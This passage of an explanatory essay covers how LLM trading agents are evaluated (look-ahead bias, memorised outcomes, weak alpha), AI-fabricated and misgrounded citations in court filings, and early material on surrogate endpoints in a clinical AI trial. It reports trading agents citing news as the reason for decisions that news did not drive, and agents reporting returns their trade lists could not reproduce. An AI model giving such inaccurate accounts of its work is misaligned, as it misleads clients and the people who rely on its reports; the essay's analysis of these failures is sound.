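Investors can make this correction only if they know how many strategies the developer tried. Variations on one idea also produce similar returns, so 100 of them count as fewer than 100 independent trials. Xu and colleagues found no such correction in any of the 18 studies they reviewed. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by its return during the test. They reported five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither adjusts for picking the best-performing setting. Developers can avoid much of the problem by committing to a strategy before testing it. *What survives honest evaluation?*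 (Gençay, 2026) formally explains why a hypothesis registered in advance needs less evidence than the winner of a broad search.

Choosing which stocks to test can also introduce hindsight. FinCon, another trading system, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, so news published during the test helped determine which companies were included. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how much this affected FinCon's returns, but the effect of hindsight can be large. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's large American companies. An investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would still be large in 2026. Held in equal amounts, the 56 stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

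### Headlines from after the close

Look-ahead bias is an error in which a backtest lets a strategy use information that was not available at the time of the trade. It can occur when a backtest matches news to prices by date and ignores the time of day, as many do. American stock markets normally close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often announce results soon afterwards. If a headline from 16:05 is matched with that day's closing price, the simulated strategy can trade on the news at a price set before it came out.

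Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned an average of 0.32% per trade on 2026 data. It lost an average of 0.067% per trade when Wang replayed each headline at the minute it was published and traded at the next morning's opening price. Almost all the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on these headlines seemed to earn 1.03% each when matched by date, but the price had already moved by the next morning.

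To check a backtest for such leaks, Wang's software picks a day, replaces every later price and headline with random ones, and replays the run. If anything the system read on or before that day changes, information has leaked from the future. The choice of day matters because the systems in this benchmark traded only every fifth day. When Wang planted leaks, checks at fixed points in the 2026 data missed every leak that lasted only one day, while checks on trading days caught all 48 leaks across the three periods.

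### Models that learned the outcome in training

A language model can introduce look-ahead bias even when every document it receives is correctly dated. If its training text includes articles about how a stock performed in 2022, it may use that knowledge in a simulation of 2022. Developers can tell the model to ignore anything later than the simulated date, but Xu and colleagues cite research showing that such instructions have limits.

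Models do retain information about past markets. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 about prices, trends and market events between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores, which included partial credit for near misses, ranged from 85% on exact prices to 93% on how stocks reacted to specific events. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

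A trading system may be able to recall an outcome without using it to make predictions, so Li and colleagues tested five systems by altering their inputs. They changed or removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and changed financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same, which they interpret as a sign that the systems were reproducing memorised patterns. But predictions could also stay the same if a system tended to buy large technology companies regardless of its inputs. In later tests by Wang, one system bought 93% of stocks that had fallen on bad news, even when the companies' identities were hidden.

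### What a drop after the cutoff can show

In the main *Profit Mirage* experiment, the five systems' returns fell by 50% to 72% after the training cutoff, and their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%. The market rose 13.8% in the earlier period and 13.4% in the later one, so a weaker market could not explain the drop.

Two markets can rise equally while different stocks lead them or prices swing by different amounts, so matching periods by the market's total return is sensible but leaves other differences. Even the returns of a strategy with no memory can drop just as much. In Wang's benchmark, a fixed rule that follows price trends returned 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, a fall of 72%, although those two markets were less alike than the pair in *Profit Mirage*. Developers may also have tuned a system on the earlier period, and returns vary by chance. When Wang ran the same model twice over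 the same period with a different random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average.

Researchers can separate these explanations better by running every test twice, once with real names and dates and once without them. A change in the market affects both versions. If the model does better with names and dates only on events from before its training cutoff, memory is the most likely reason.

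Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, used this design on 598 earnings announcements by large American companies. Before its cutoff, a system built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.326% per announcement when given the companies' names and 0.014% without them. After the cutoff, it lost 0.255% per announcement with the names and did worse than it did without them. Names made little difference before or after the cutoff for the three other models that ran every announcement, so memory can inflate a backtest but does not always do so.

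Hiding company names has drawbacks too. A model may still recognise a famous crash from the price movements alone. Hiding the name can also remove information that an investor could properly use, such as whether the company is a bank or a drug maker. In a second test, on stocks that had fallen after bad news, seeing the names helped one model pick better stocks even in the period after its training cutoff, when it could not have known what came next.

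Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the influence of what the model has memorised. They run the model on two prompts, one containing the financial data and the other containing only the company, the date and an instruction meant to draw out those memories. As the model chooses each word, the method lowers the scores of words that the second prompt makes likely. The reduction is larger when the model is unusually confident about that particular date, and small when its assessment of the company is steady.

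The correction reduced simulated returns for 2010 to 2020 by an average of 67% for the most affected model. It also raised the rank correlation between eleven models' Sharpe ratios in that decade and in 2025, after their training data ended, from 0.78 to 0.85. The improvement is modest, and lower returns alone would not show that the method had removed memory rather than useful reasoning. Xu and colleagues also point out that the researchers used data from after the cutoff to set the correction's strength.

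### Ninety-one runs without significant alpha

Wang's benchmark combines several of these safeguards. It covers the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, when the market mostly rose. Six models from four companies each started with $100,000, chose their holdings after every fifth trading day, and paid realistic trading costs. The 91 runs included some with real names and some without.

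None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, movements of the market and of common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day. Compared with these random trades, the real ones ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would put them at the 50th. Unusually good runs were about as common as unusually bad ones, with seven above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. Chance would put four or five in each group. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid company identities in a benchmark of Chinese stocks. According to Wang, they also found that agents earned most of their return from market and style exposure.

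In a falling market, returns alone can make a low stock allocation look like skill. In 2022, when SPY lost 18.6%, every model beat it on average in the tests without names, and two made small gains. The systems held only 44% of their money in stocks that year, and a portfolio that is mostly in Treasury bills loses less when stocks fall. Their timing in the 2020 crash was poor. They held 69% in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

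In further runs with two of the models, Wang removed all headlines or gave each stock another company's headlines. Neither change measurably lowered returns. When the models had the right headlines, they gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, so a client who read those explanations would have thought the news mattered more than it did.

A single run is weak evidence, because its estimated alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. Even a system with an excellent true alpha of 5% would usually fail to reach statistical significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a large average skill is unlikely. The result covers only small and mid-size models with a plain prompt, trading some of the world's most closely watched stocks once a week.

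The systems were good at following a mandate. A single instruction to hold at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30 percentage points and its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, by 9.4 points. A manager could use such a system to carry out rules that people have chosen, even if it can't find good investments itself.

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that alpha reported in studies of trading agents is not evidence that the agents are ready for use. According to harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, the paper sets six minimum reporting protocols and recommends a similar division of labour. Language models would only extract information from news and filings, separate quantitative models would make the forecasts, and other modules would control risk and place the trades. Evaluators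 could then test each part on its own, much like the conceptual checks that banks apply to their models. But when a language model scores an old filing, information in its training data about what happened next could still affect the score.

### Earnings and bad news

A system that trades once a week may be too slow to profit from news, since prices adjust quickly. Wang's earnings study therefore looked at two times when a trade might still be profitable: just before a scheduled announcement, and after a stock has fallen at least 3% on bad news. The study tested five models from four companies, but used only recent events for one model. Some versions reasoned in stages about what the market expected, how rival companies had fared and what insiders were doing.

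No system beat the simple rule of buying before every announcement, which would have earned an average of 0.18% per trade after costs. The rule would have gained 0.71% per trade in 2020 and lost 0.33% in 2026. The systems mostly bought too, and their results rose and fell with the rule's. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, did at least as well as the systems using only the numbers. After bad news, the Gemini system judged 368 of 385 price falls to be larger than the news justified, and bought almost everything.

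Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction correctly for 57.9% of the 598 announcements. No system that also read headlines and financial data did better than 54.5%. Luna's score without that data was 59.2% for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for those after it. The drop alone could be due to chance, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff. But luck would rarely produce 59.2% over the 461 earlier announcements, and a model given so little has little to draw on except what it learned in training.

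### Agents that build their own backtests

People now also ask AI agents to design a strategy, find the data and run the backtest. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents and one model without tools on ten such tasks, three times each. Another language model played the investor. It had a detailed strategy but began with a vague request, and revealed each detail only when the agent raised it. Programs then checked where the data came from, whether the backtest used data from after the date being simulated, and whether the reported returns followed from the list of trades.

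The simulated investor was satisfied in 23% of the 150 sessions, but all of those failed a program check. The coding agents' 120 sessions dropped out as follows.

| Requirement, added to those above it | Sessions that met it |
|---|---|
| Delivered the strategy the investor wanted | 25 |
| Kept its data within the agreed cutoff date | 15 |
| Ran the backtest without look-ahead | 14 |
| Supplied trades that reproduce the reported returns | 0 |

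Most sessions failed at the first step. The agents raised only 54% to 64% of the details they had not been told, and usually guessed the rest wrong. The last requirement is strict. An agent that left some trades out of its list would fail even if its return were right, but an investor could not confirm that return without the full list. Human experts blamed the agents for 88% of the failures, which suggests that the simulated investor caused few of them. An agent that kept a memory between sessions and received feedback from the checks eventually learned all ten tasks, so the standard can be met.

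### Evidence for real skill

The most promising evidence comes from studies that use language models to read headlines rather than manage a portfolio. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang had ChatGPT rate whether headlines were good or bad for a company, using news from after its training data ended, so memory can't easily explain their results. As Wang summarises them, the ratings predicted returns over the next days, and prices reacted more slowly to bad news and to news about small companies. Wang's own headline scores also predicted returns slightly, but for large companies the gain was smaller than the cost of trading on it. Small companies may offer more, though their shares are usually more expensive to trade. Language models can probably extract some useful information from news, but it is unclear whether investors can profit from it after trading costs.

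In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) extended the backtests to two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds, and the advantage of the language-model strategies shrank. The models' training data probably covered most of those years. Any memory of them should have improved the results, so this result is stronger evidence against the strategies than a poor result on new data would be.

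Live trading removes look-ahead bias because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's paper account, which records trades at market prices without real money, gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The account also had a larger maximum drawdown than SPY. More importantly, it ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' advice, so the gain is hardly evidence about language models.

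Even the account's lead of 20 percentage points over the fund could be luck. If the gap between them normally varies by 25 points a year, an account managed without skill would have about a one in eight chance of being at least 20 points ahead after five and a half months.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a much larger record involving real money, in which agents traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days through 3,505 user-funded accounts. It is valuable for showing how such agents behave, but the accounts aren't separate tests of skill. They all used the same language model in the same small market over the same three weeks, and a rise in those currencies would have raised the value of most accounts together. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) also tests models on live markets, but Wang notes that its 50-day test can't be repeated with a newer model.

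### How long a live record needs to be

The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. To be convincing, a strategy's measured ratio needs to be about two standard errors above zero, which means about 2 after one year. The table shows how long a record is needed for strategies with different true Sharpe ratios.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of a convincing result | Years for an 80% chance | Years for an even chance if it is one of 100 tested |
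|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 | 49 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold of about 3.5 standard errors, because at least one of 100 strategies can easily reach two standard errors by luck. That column also applies to picking the leader of a public ranking of trading agents, even though the trading was live.

Alpha takes similarly long to establish. With the standard error in Wang's benchmark, establishing an alpha of 5% a year would take about eight years of data, and 3% would take about 23. A system that hedges away market movements has steadier returns, so its alpha can be established sooner. Researchers can also score individual trades, as Wang did with 9,101, but trades made on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trades.

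A few months of live profit is too little evidence for an ordinary strategy, and an investor could reasonably ask for four or more years. Few language models stay in use that long. If the developer replaces the model after a year, the earlier record describes a different system, although it is still some evidence about the people who run it. An investor who can't wait could ask for a year or more of real-money trading that includes a falling market. The developer would need to fix the strategy and benchmark beforehand and report every account, including those it closed. Tests with names hidden and tests on data from after the training cutoff could support that record. The investor would still be taking a risk and should limit the amount invested accordingly.

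## Legal documents that read well and are wrong

A lawyer can look up a court decision in about a minute, yet lawyers still file briefs that cite decisions no court ever made. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these errors, gives one reason in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal citations always follow the same format, so a language model can easily fill it with names and numbers that belong to no real case. People usually call false output like this a hallucination. Invented cases are the easiest errors to find, but a brief without any can still mislead the court.

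### Six tests of a citation

A citation names an earlier decision and gives its location. For example, 37 N.Y.3d 169 means page 169 in volume 37 of a series of New York court reports. Lawyers cite decisions to support their claims about what the law is, and a citation properly supports a claim only if it passes six tests.

| Test | How a lawyer checks it |
|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the name and the number together |
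| The quotation is exact | Compare it with the text of the decision |
| The decision supports the statement | Read how the judge resolved the point |
| It is still good law | Look for later decisions or statutes that overturned it |
| It carries weight in this court | Find out whether this judge has to follow the court that decided it |
| It helps the client | Compare the argument with what the client wants |

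In an invented example, a landlord in Ohio changes the locks on a café because the rent is late. The café owner's lawyer uses a drafting tool, which writes that a landlord who does this must pay the tenant's lost profits and quotes a decision called *Harlan v. Pike Street*. The lawyer finds *Harlan* in a database, and the quoted sentence is there word for word. But the judge was summarising the tenant's argument in that sentence, and rejected it two pages later. A program that checked only whether the case exists and the quotation matches would approve the citation, even though the decision doesn't support the claim. The landlord's lawyer could cite the same decision against the café.

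Even if the judge in *Harlan* had accepted the argument, the citation could fail a later test. A higher court might have overturned the decision last year. If the decision came from Texas, an Ohio judge could find it persuasive but would be free to ignore it. A citation that passed the first five tests might still hurt the owner's case. American courts usually order somebody to undo a wrong only when money wouldn't make up for it, so a brief about how much the landlord owes her could weaken her request to get back into the café.

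Confirming that a cited case exists is harder than it looks. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the case made such errors famous. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that when the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers handed in copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge attached one fake decision to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then loaded the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same number, so a working link proves only that the number belongs to some case.

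Software called a citator helps with the fourth test by marking decisions that later courts have overturned, but it may not flag a decision that relies on an overturned one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer about abortion law from Lexis+ AI, a research tool. The tool cited a real decision that no court had overturned, and the citator marked it as sound. But the answer relied on that decision's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer who trusted the mark would have argued for a legal standard that no longer applied.

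### Counting the failures

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases, or 59%, and lawyers for 587, or 39%.

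Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53% of them, descriptions that didn't match a real case 26%, and false quotations 20%. Other kinds are rare in the database, with just over 30 errors for outdated advice and just over 15 for repealed laws, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

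These shares probably reflect what courts notice as much as what AI gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented case and 3,000 misdescribe a real one. If courts catch half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will record 500 invented cases and 300 misdescribed ones, although misdescription was three times as common. Lawyers also relied on outdated law long before AI, so a judge who sees it in a filing has little reason to suspect AI.

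In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador called Kyra, one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't notice they were fake and cited them too, including in a draft order that a judge then signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026).

The problem grew between 2025 and 2026. Legal Reader, using Charlotin's data, counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. American courts issued 17 such decisions on March 31 alone, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026).

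But the pace within 2026 may have levelled off. The Los Angeles Times gave the worldwide total as 1,174 in late March, and Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on May 17. The database grew by about 5.5 cases a day in the spring and by about five a day from then until October. These rates are rough because Charlotin adds some decisions long after courts issue them. If the pace has steadied, lawyers may have started checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped mentioning errors that they now see every week.

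Nobody can work out an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many errors go unnoticed. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that many hallucinations go undetected and that judges don't mention all the ones they find. It adds that most American decisions come from state trial courts, which seldom publish them where Charlotin could see them. Self-represented people make up a large share of the cases, but they may use AI for more of their filings than lawyers do, so their share doesn't prove that they are more careless.

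The same gap undermines comparisons between tools. The Straits Times article says the data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. If lawyers used ChatGPT only twice as often as the specialised products, those products would have more recorded failures per use. Tests with a known number of questions are a much better way to compare tools.

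The size of a penalty doesn't measure how bad a document was, because courts often set the amount according to how the lawyer behaved afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the lawyers' entries, with a median of $3,000. The largest, $110,204, was in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

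### Three rounds of checking by machine

In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a toy company's trademark claims against his client, Affable Avenue. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found at least 13 cases in Feldman's brief that didn't exist and eight real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. When MacMull told him, Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft. MacMull refused and reported the errors to the court. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened next in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

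Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply dwelt on the scribes of ancient libraries and appeared to quote the judge's ruling in *Mata*, but the quotation came from an article about the case on a law firm's website. In August, while waiting for the hearing on his conduct, Feldman filed another brief. It cited a *Himmelstein* case whose name and number matched no decision, although he had cited the correct *Himmelstein* earlier in the lawsuit. In his defence, he sent Failla a screenshot of search results that included a third case with a similar name. That case was real, but it concerned credit reporting and never mentioned the New York law he was discussing.

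At the hearing, Failla asked Feldman how a quarter of the cases in his first brief could be fake. He corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He said he had found cases through Google and a cheaper research service because he didn't have time to go to a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the errors. Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but found the rest of his explanation incoherent. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if all of it were true, because a lawyer must at least read the cases he cites.

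Second and third rounds of review add little when they work in a similar way to the first, because programs that check whether a citation looks plausible tend to miss the same fakes. If each round caught 70% of the fake citations independently of the others, fewer than 3% would survive all three, but similar checks are rarely independent. Looking up each name and number in a reliable database would probably have exposed all 14.

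Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith by filing more unchecked citations after several warnings. She did not object to the use of AI in legal research. After considering whether a lesser penalty would be enough, she struck Affable's motion papers on February 5, 2026, and entered default judgment against the company, with damages to be decided later. Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. American law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do, so the company's likely remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes. To win, Affable would normally have to argue its original case in the malpractice suit and prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result.

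### Right on the merits

A client can still win when the lawyer's filing contains false citations. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in the Straits Times article, that some lawyers win anyway because they were right on the merits. In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana found seven quotations in a motion that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer had asked Claude, the chatbot that wrote the brief, to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. Edwards fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion. Although the client gained something, the lawyer's work wasn't a success, because he had breached his duties to the court.

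Judges and their clerks do their own research, so if a brief states the law correctly but cites an invented case for it, the judge may find a real one and the argument can still succeed. The share of motions won is therefore a misleading measure of a drafting tool, because it would credit the tool with the judge's corrections. It would also leave out the burden on everyone else. Linda Kevins, a New York judge quoted in the article, complained that such errors waste the time and money of both the court and the opposing party.

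### Testing research tools

Most research tools sold to lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a database of real legal documents, then gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. This should reduce the number of invented cases, and some sellers made strong claims about their tools in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

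Magesh and colleagues tested that claim and others in 2024 by putting 202 questions to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They fixed the questions in advance so that they couldn't choose ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that didn't support it. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "no" is wrong, and "yes" is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They classed a right answer with no source as incomplete.

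A misgrounded answer is harder to catch than one that is wrong or has no source. A missing source is obvious, and a lawyer who knows the field will often spot a wrong answer. But a lawyer who already believes a misgrounded answer has little reason to open its source, and the problem may surface only when the judge or the opponent reads the source. Magesh and colleagues also show that a promise of *linked* citations guarantees little, since a tool could keep it by linking to the same real case in reply to every question.

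The three legal tools each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Buyers should compare accuracy as well as hallucination rates, because a tool can hallucinate less often by answering very little.

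These rates apply to whole answers, and a single false statement made an answer count as wrong. If errors are independent, a tool that gets 98% of its statements right would still make at least one error in about 18% of answers that contain ten statements. Roughly a third of the questions concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, and about a tenth contained a false premise, such as a mistaken belief about how a judge had voted. A lawyer who asks simpler questions would probably see fewer errors.

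The results are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study doesn't cover two products from 2025, Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill reports that a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, admitted using CoCounsel, and that the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. The case shows that newer tools still make errors, but one case doesn't show how often.

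A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared AI tools with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. The AI responses, collected in July 2025, came from ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, about the same as the specialised products, but they averaged six points higher for the quality of their sources.

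The gap between the products and the lawyers may be smaller than it looks. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which lost marks for omitting parts of the model answer that a client might not have needed. They also did better than the products on four of the ten question types. Most participants, human and AI, did worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders were missing from the study. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well such products perform in general.

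The two studies don't show how much the tools improved between 2024 and 2025, because they measured different things. Accuracy made up 50% of Vals AI's overall score, sources 40% and presentation 10%. An answer with half marks for accuracy and full marks for the rest would therefore score 75%, about the same as the products' average, and a supervising lawyer would still have to find the errors in it.

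### Whether the time saved survives the checking

Vals AI tested the tools and the lawyers separately, but most lawyers who use AI still do part of the work themselves. The best evidence on how well people do legal work with AI comes from randomised trials with law students. In the first, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders who didn't know which students had used it scored the work. The students with GPT-4 were consistently and considerably faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every task.

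Daniel Schwarcz and other researchers then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Law students completed six tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview reasoning model, or with no AI. There were 137 students, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now sells Vincent. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview, according to the working paper. At the same quality, doubling productivity would cut a four-hour task to two hours.

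According to the summary of the trial in AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), o1-preview made the analysis deeper but introduced new hallucinations, while work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done with no AI. A grader could reasonably give a high mark to a memo with excellent analysis and one invented case, but a lawyer who filed it could face sanctions.

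Practising lawyers may save less time than these figures suggest, because they have to read what they cite. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief without AI, including five hours reading the 20 cases it cites. With AI, she has a polished draft in four hours, and a firm that timed only the draft would report a saving of 60%. But she still has to spend five hours reading the cases, which brings the total to nine hours and the saving to one. If four of the cases turn out not to support the brief and each takes half an hour to replace, the total is 11 hours, one more than without AI.

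A more accurate tool reduces the time lawyers spend replacing bad citations, but they still can't safely skip reading the cited sources. If 1% of a tool's citations are bad and the errors are independent, a brief with 60 citations has about a 45% chance of containing at least one bad citation. The need for checking also makes any gain in efficiency difficult to measure, according to a report on law firms' trials of AI products that Magesh and colleagues cite.

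The saving may still be worthwhile, because the trial by Schwarcz and his colleagues found that AI made the work better as well as faster. A nine-hour brief that includes an argument the lawyer would have missed could be worth more to the client than a ten-hour brief without it. Using AI also doesn't necessarily make lawyers worse at checking it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports another randomised trial, in which students who used AI early in a task did better later, even after the researchers took it away. The participants in all three trials were students, who had no real clients and no opponent looking for mistakes.

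Some of the checking also falls on people who didn't use the tool. Litigators now have to look for invented cases in their opponents' filings as well as their own, as the Los Angeles Times notes, and their clients usually pay for that time. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court tried to shift some of this work back to the filers. According to UNC Law Library, it changed the state's court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

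Lawyers can save time by letting software do the checks that only require matching. A program connected to a reliable database can look up every case, compare every quotation with the original and flag decisions that later courts have overturned. The lawyer can then spend her time judging whether each decision supports the argument and helps the client. AI is also more useful when wrong answers are quick to discard. If a lawyer asks a tool to list the weakest citations in an opponent's brief, she can look up each one in minutes and drop any false alarms before filing.

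## Better clinical decisions without better patient outcomes

Clinicians can't check in advance whether a treatment plan will work, the way lawyers can check a citation before filing a brief, so researchers who test AI in clinics often ask other physicians to rate the plan. These ratings are a proxy for patient outcomes, and other proxies have badly misled doctors in the past.

### When a substitute for health deserves trust

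The FDA defines a surrogate endpoint as a clinical trial measure that substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. A drug can lower most patients' blood pressure within weeks, but strokes are uncommon and may take years to occur. Trials with surrogate endpoints can therefore be smaller, shorter and cheaper, as *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* explains.

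In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats in heart-attack survivors. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1986, tested this. Researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to the drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. They could also trigger dangerous heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats doesn't capture.

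*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence that support a surrogate, taken from international guidance on drug trials: a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the outcome, data showing that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Before CAST, there was evidence of the first two kinds for extra heartbeats, but not the third.

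The third kind is the hardest to get. A single study can compare its patients and show that those with fewer symptoms live longer. But *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that it takes several trials to show how far a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Each trial supplies only one pair of effects to compare.

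In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test, under which a surrogate is valid if a treatment affects it exactly when the treatment affects the true outcome. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls this scientifically sound but impractical for most trials. Read literally, the test also considers only whether there is an effect, not its direction. The CAST drugs affected both extra beats and deaths, so their results alone would not violate it.

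American regulators divide surrogate endpoints into validated, reasonably likely and candidate endpoints, according to a glossary from OMERACT, a group that develops outcome measures for rheumatology trials. Physicians' ratings of a treatment plan measure process rather than biology, but researchers use them as surrogates when they take better ratings as a sign that patients will do better. On the regulators' scale, such ratings are at most candidate endpoints. Better plans plausibly help patients, but researchers still have to show that an AI system that raises the ratings also improves health.

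### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic health record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is a warning the clinician can choose to open. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore its advice.

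*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month to get used to AI Consult, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

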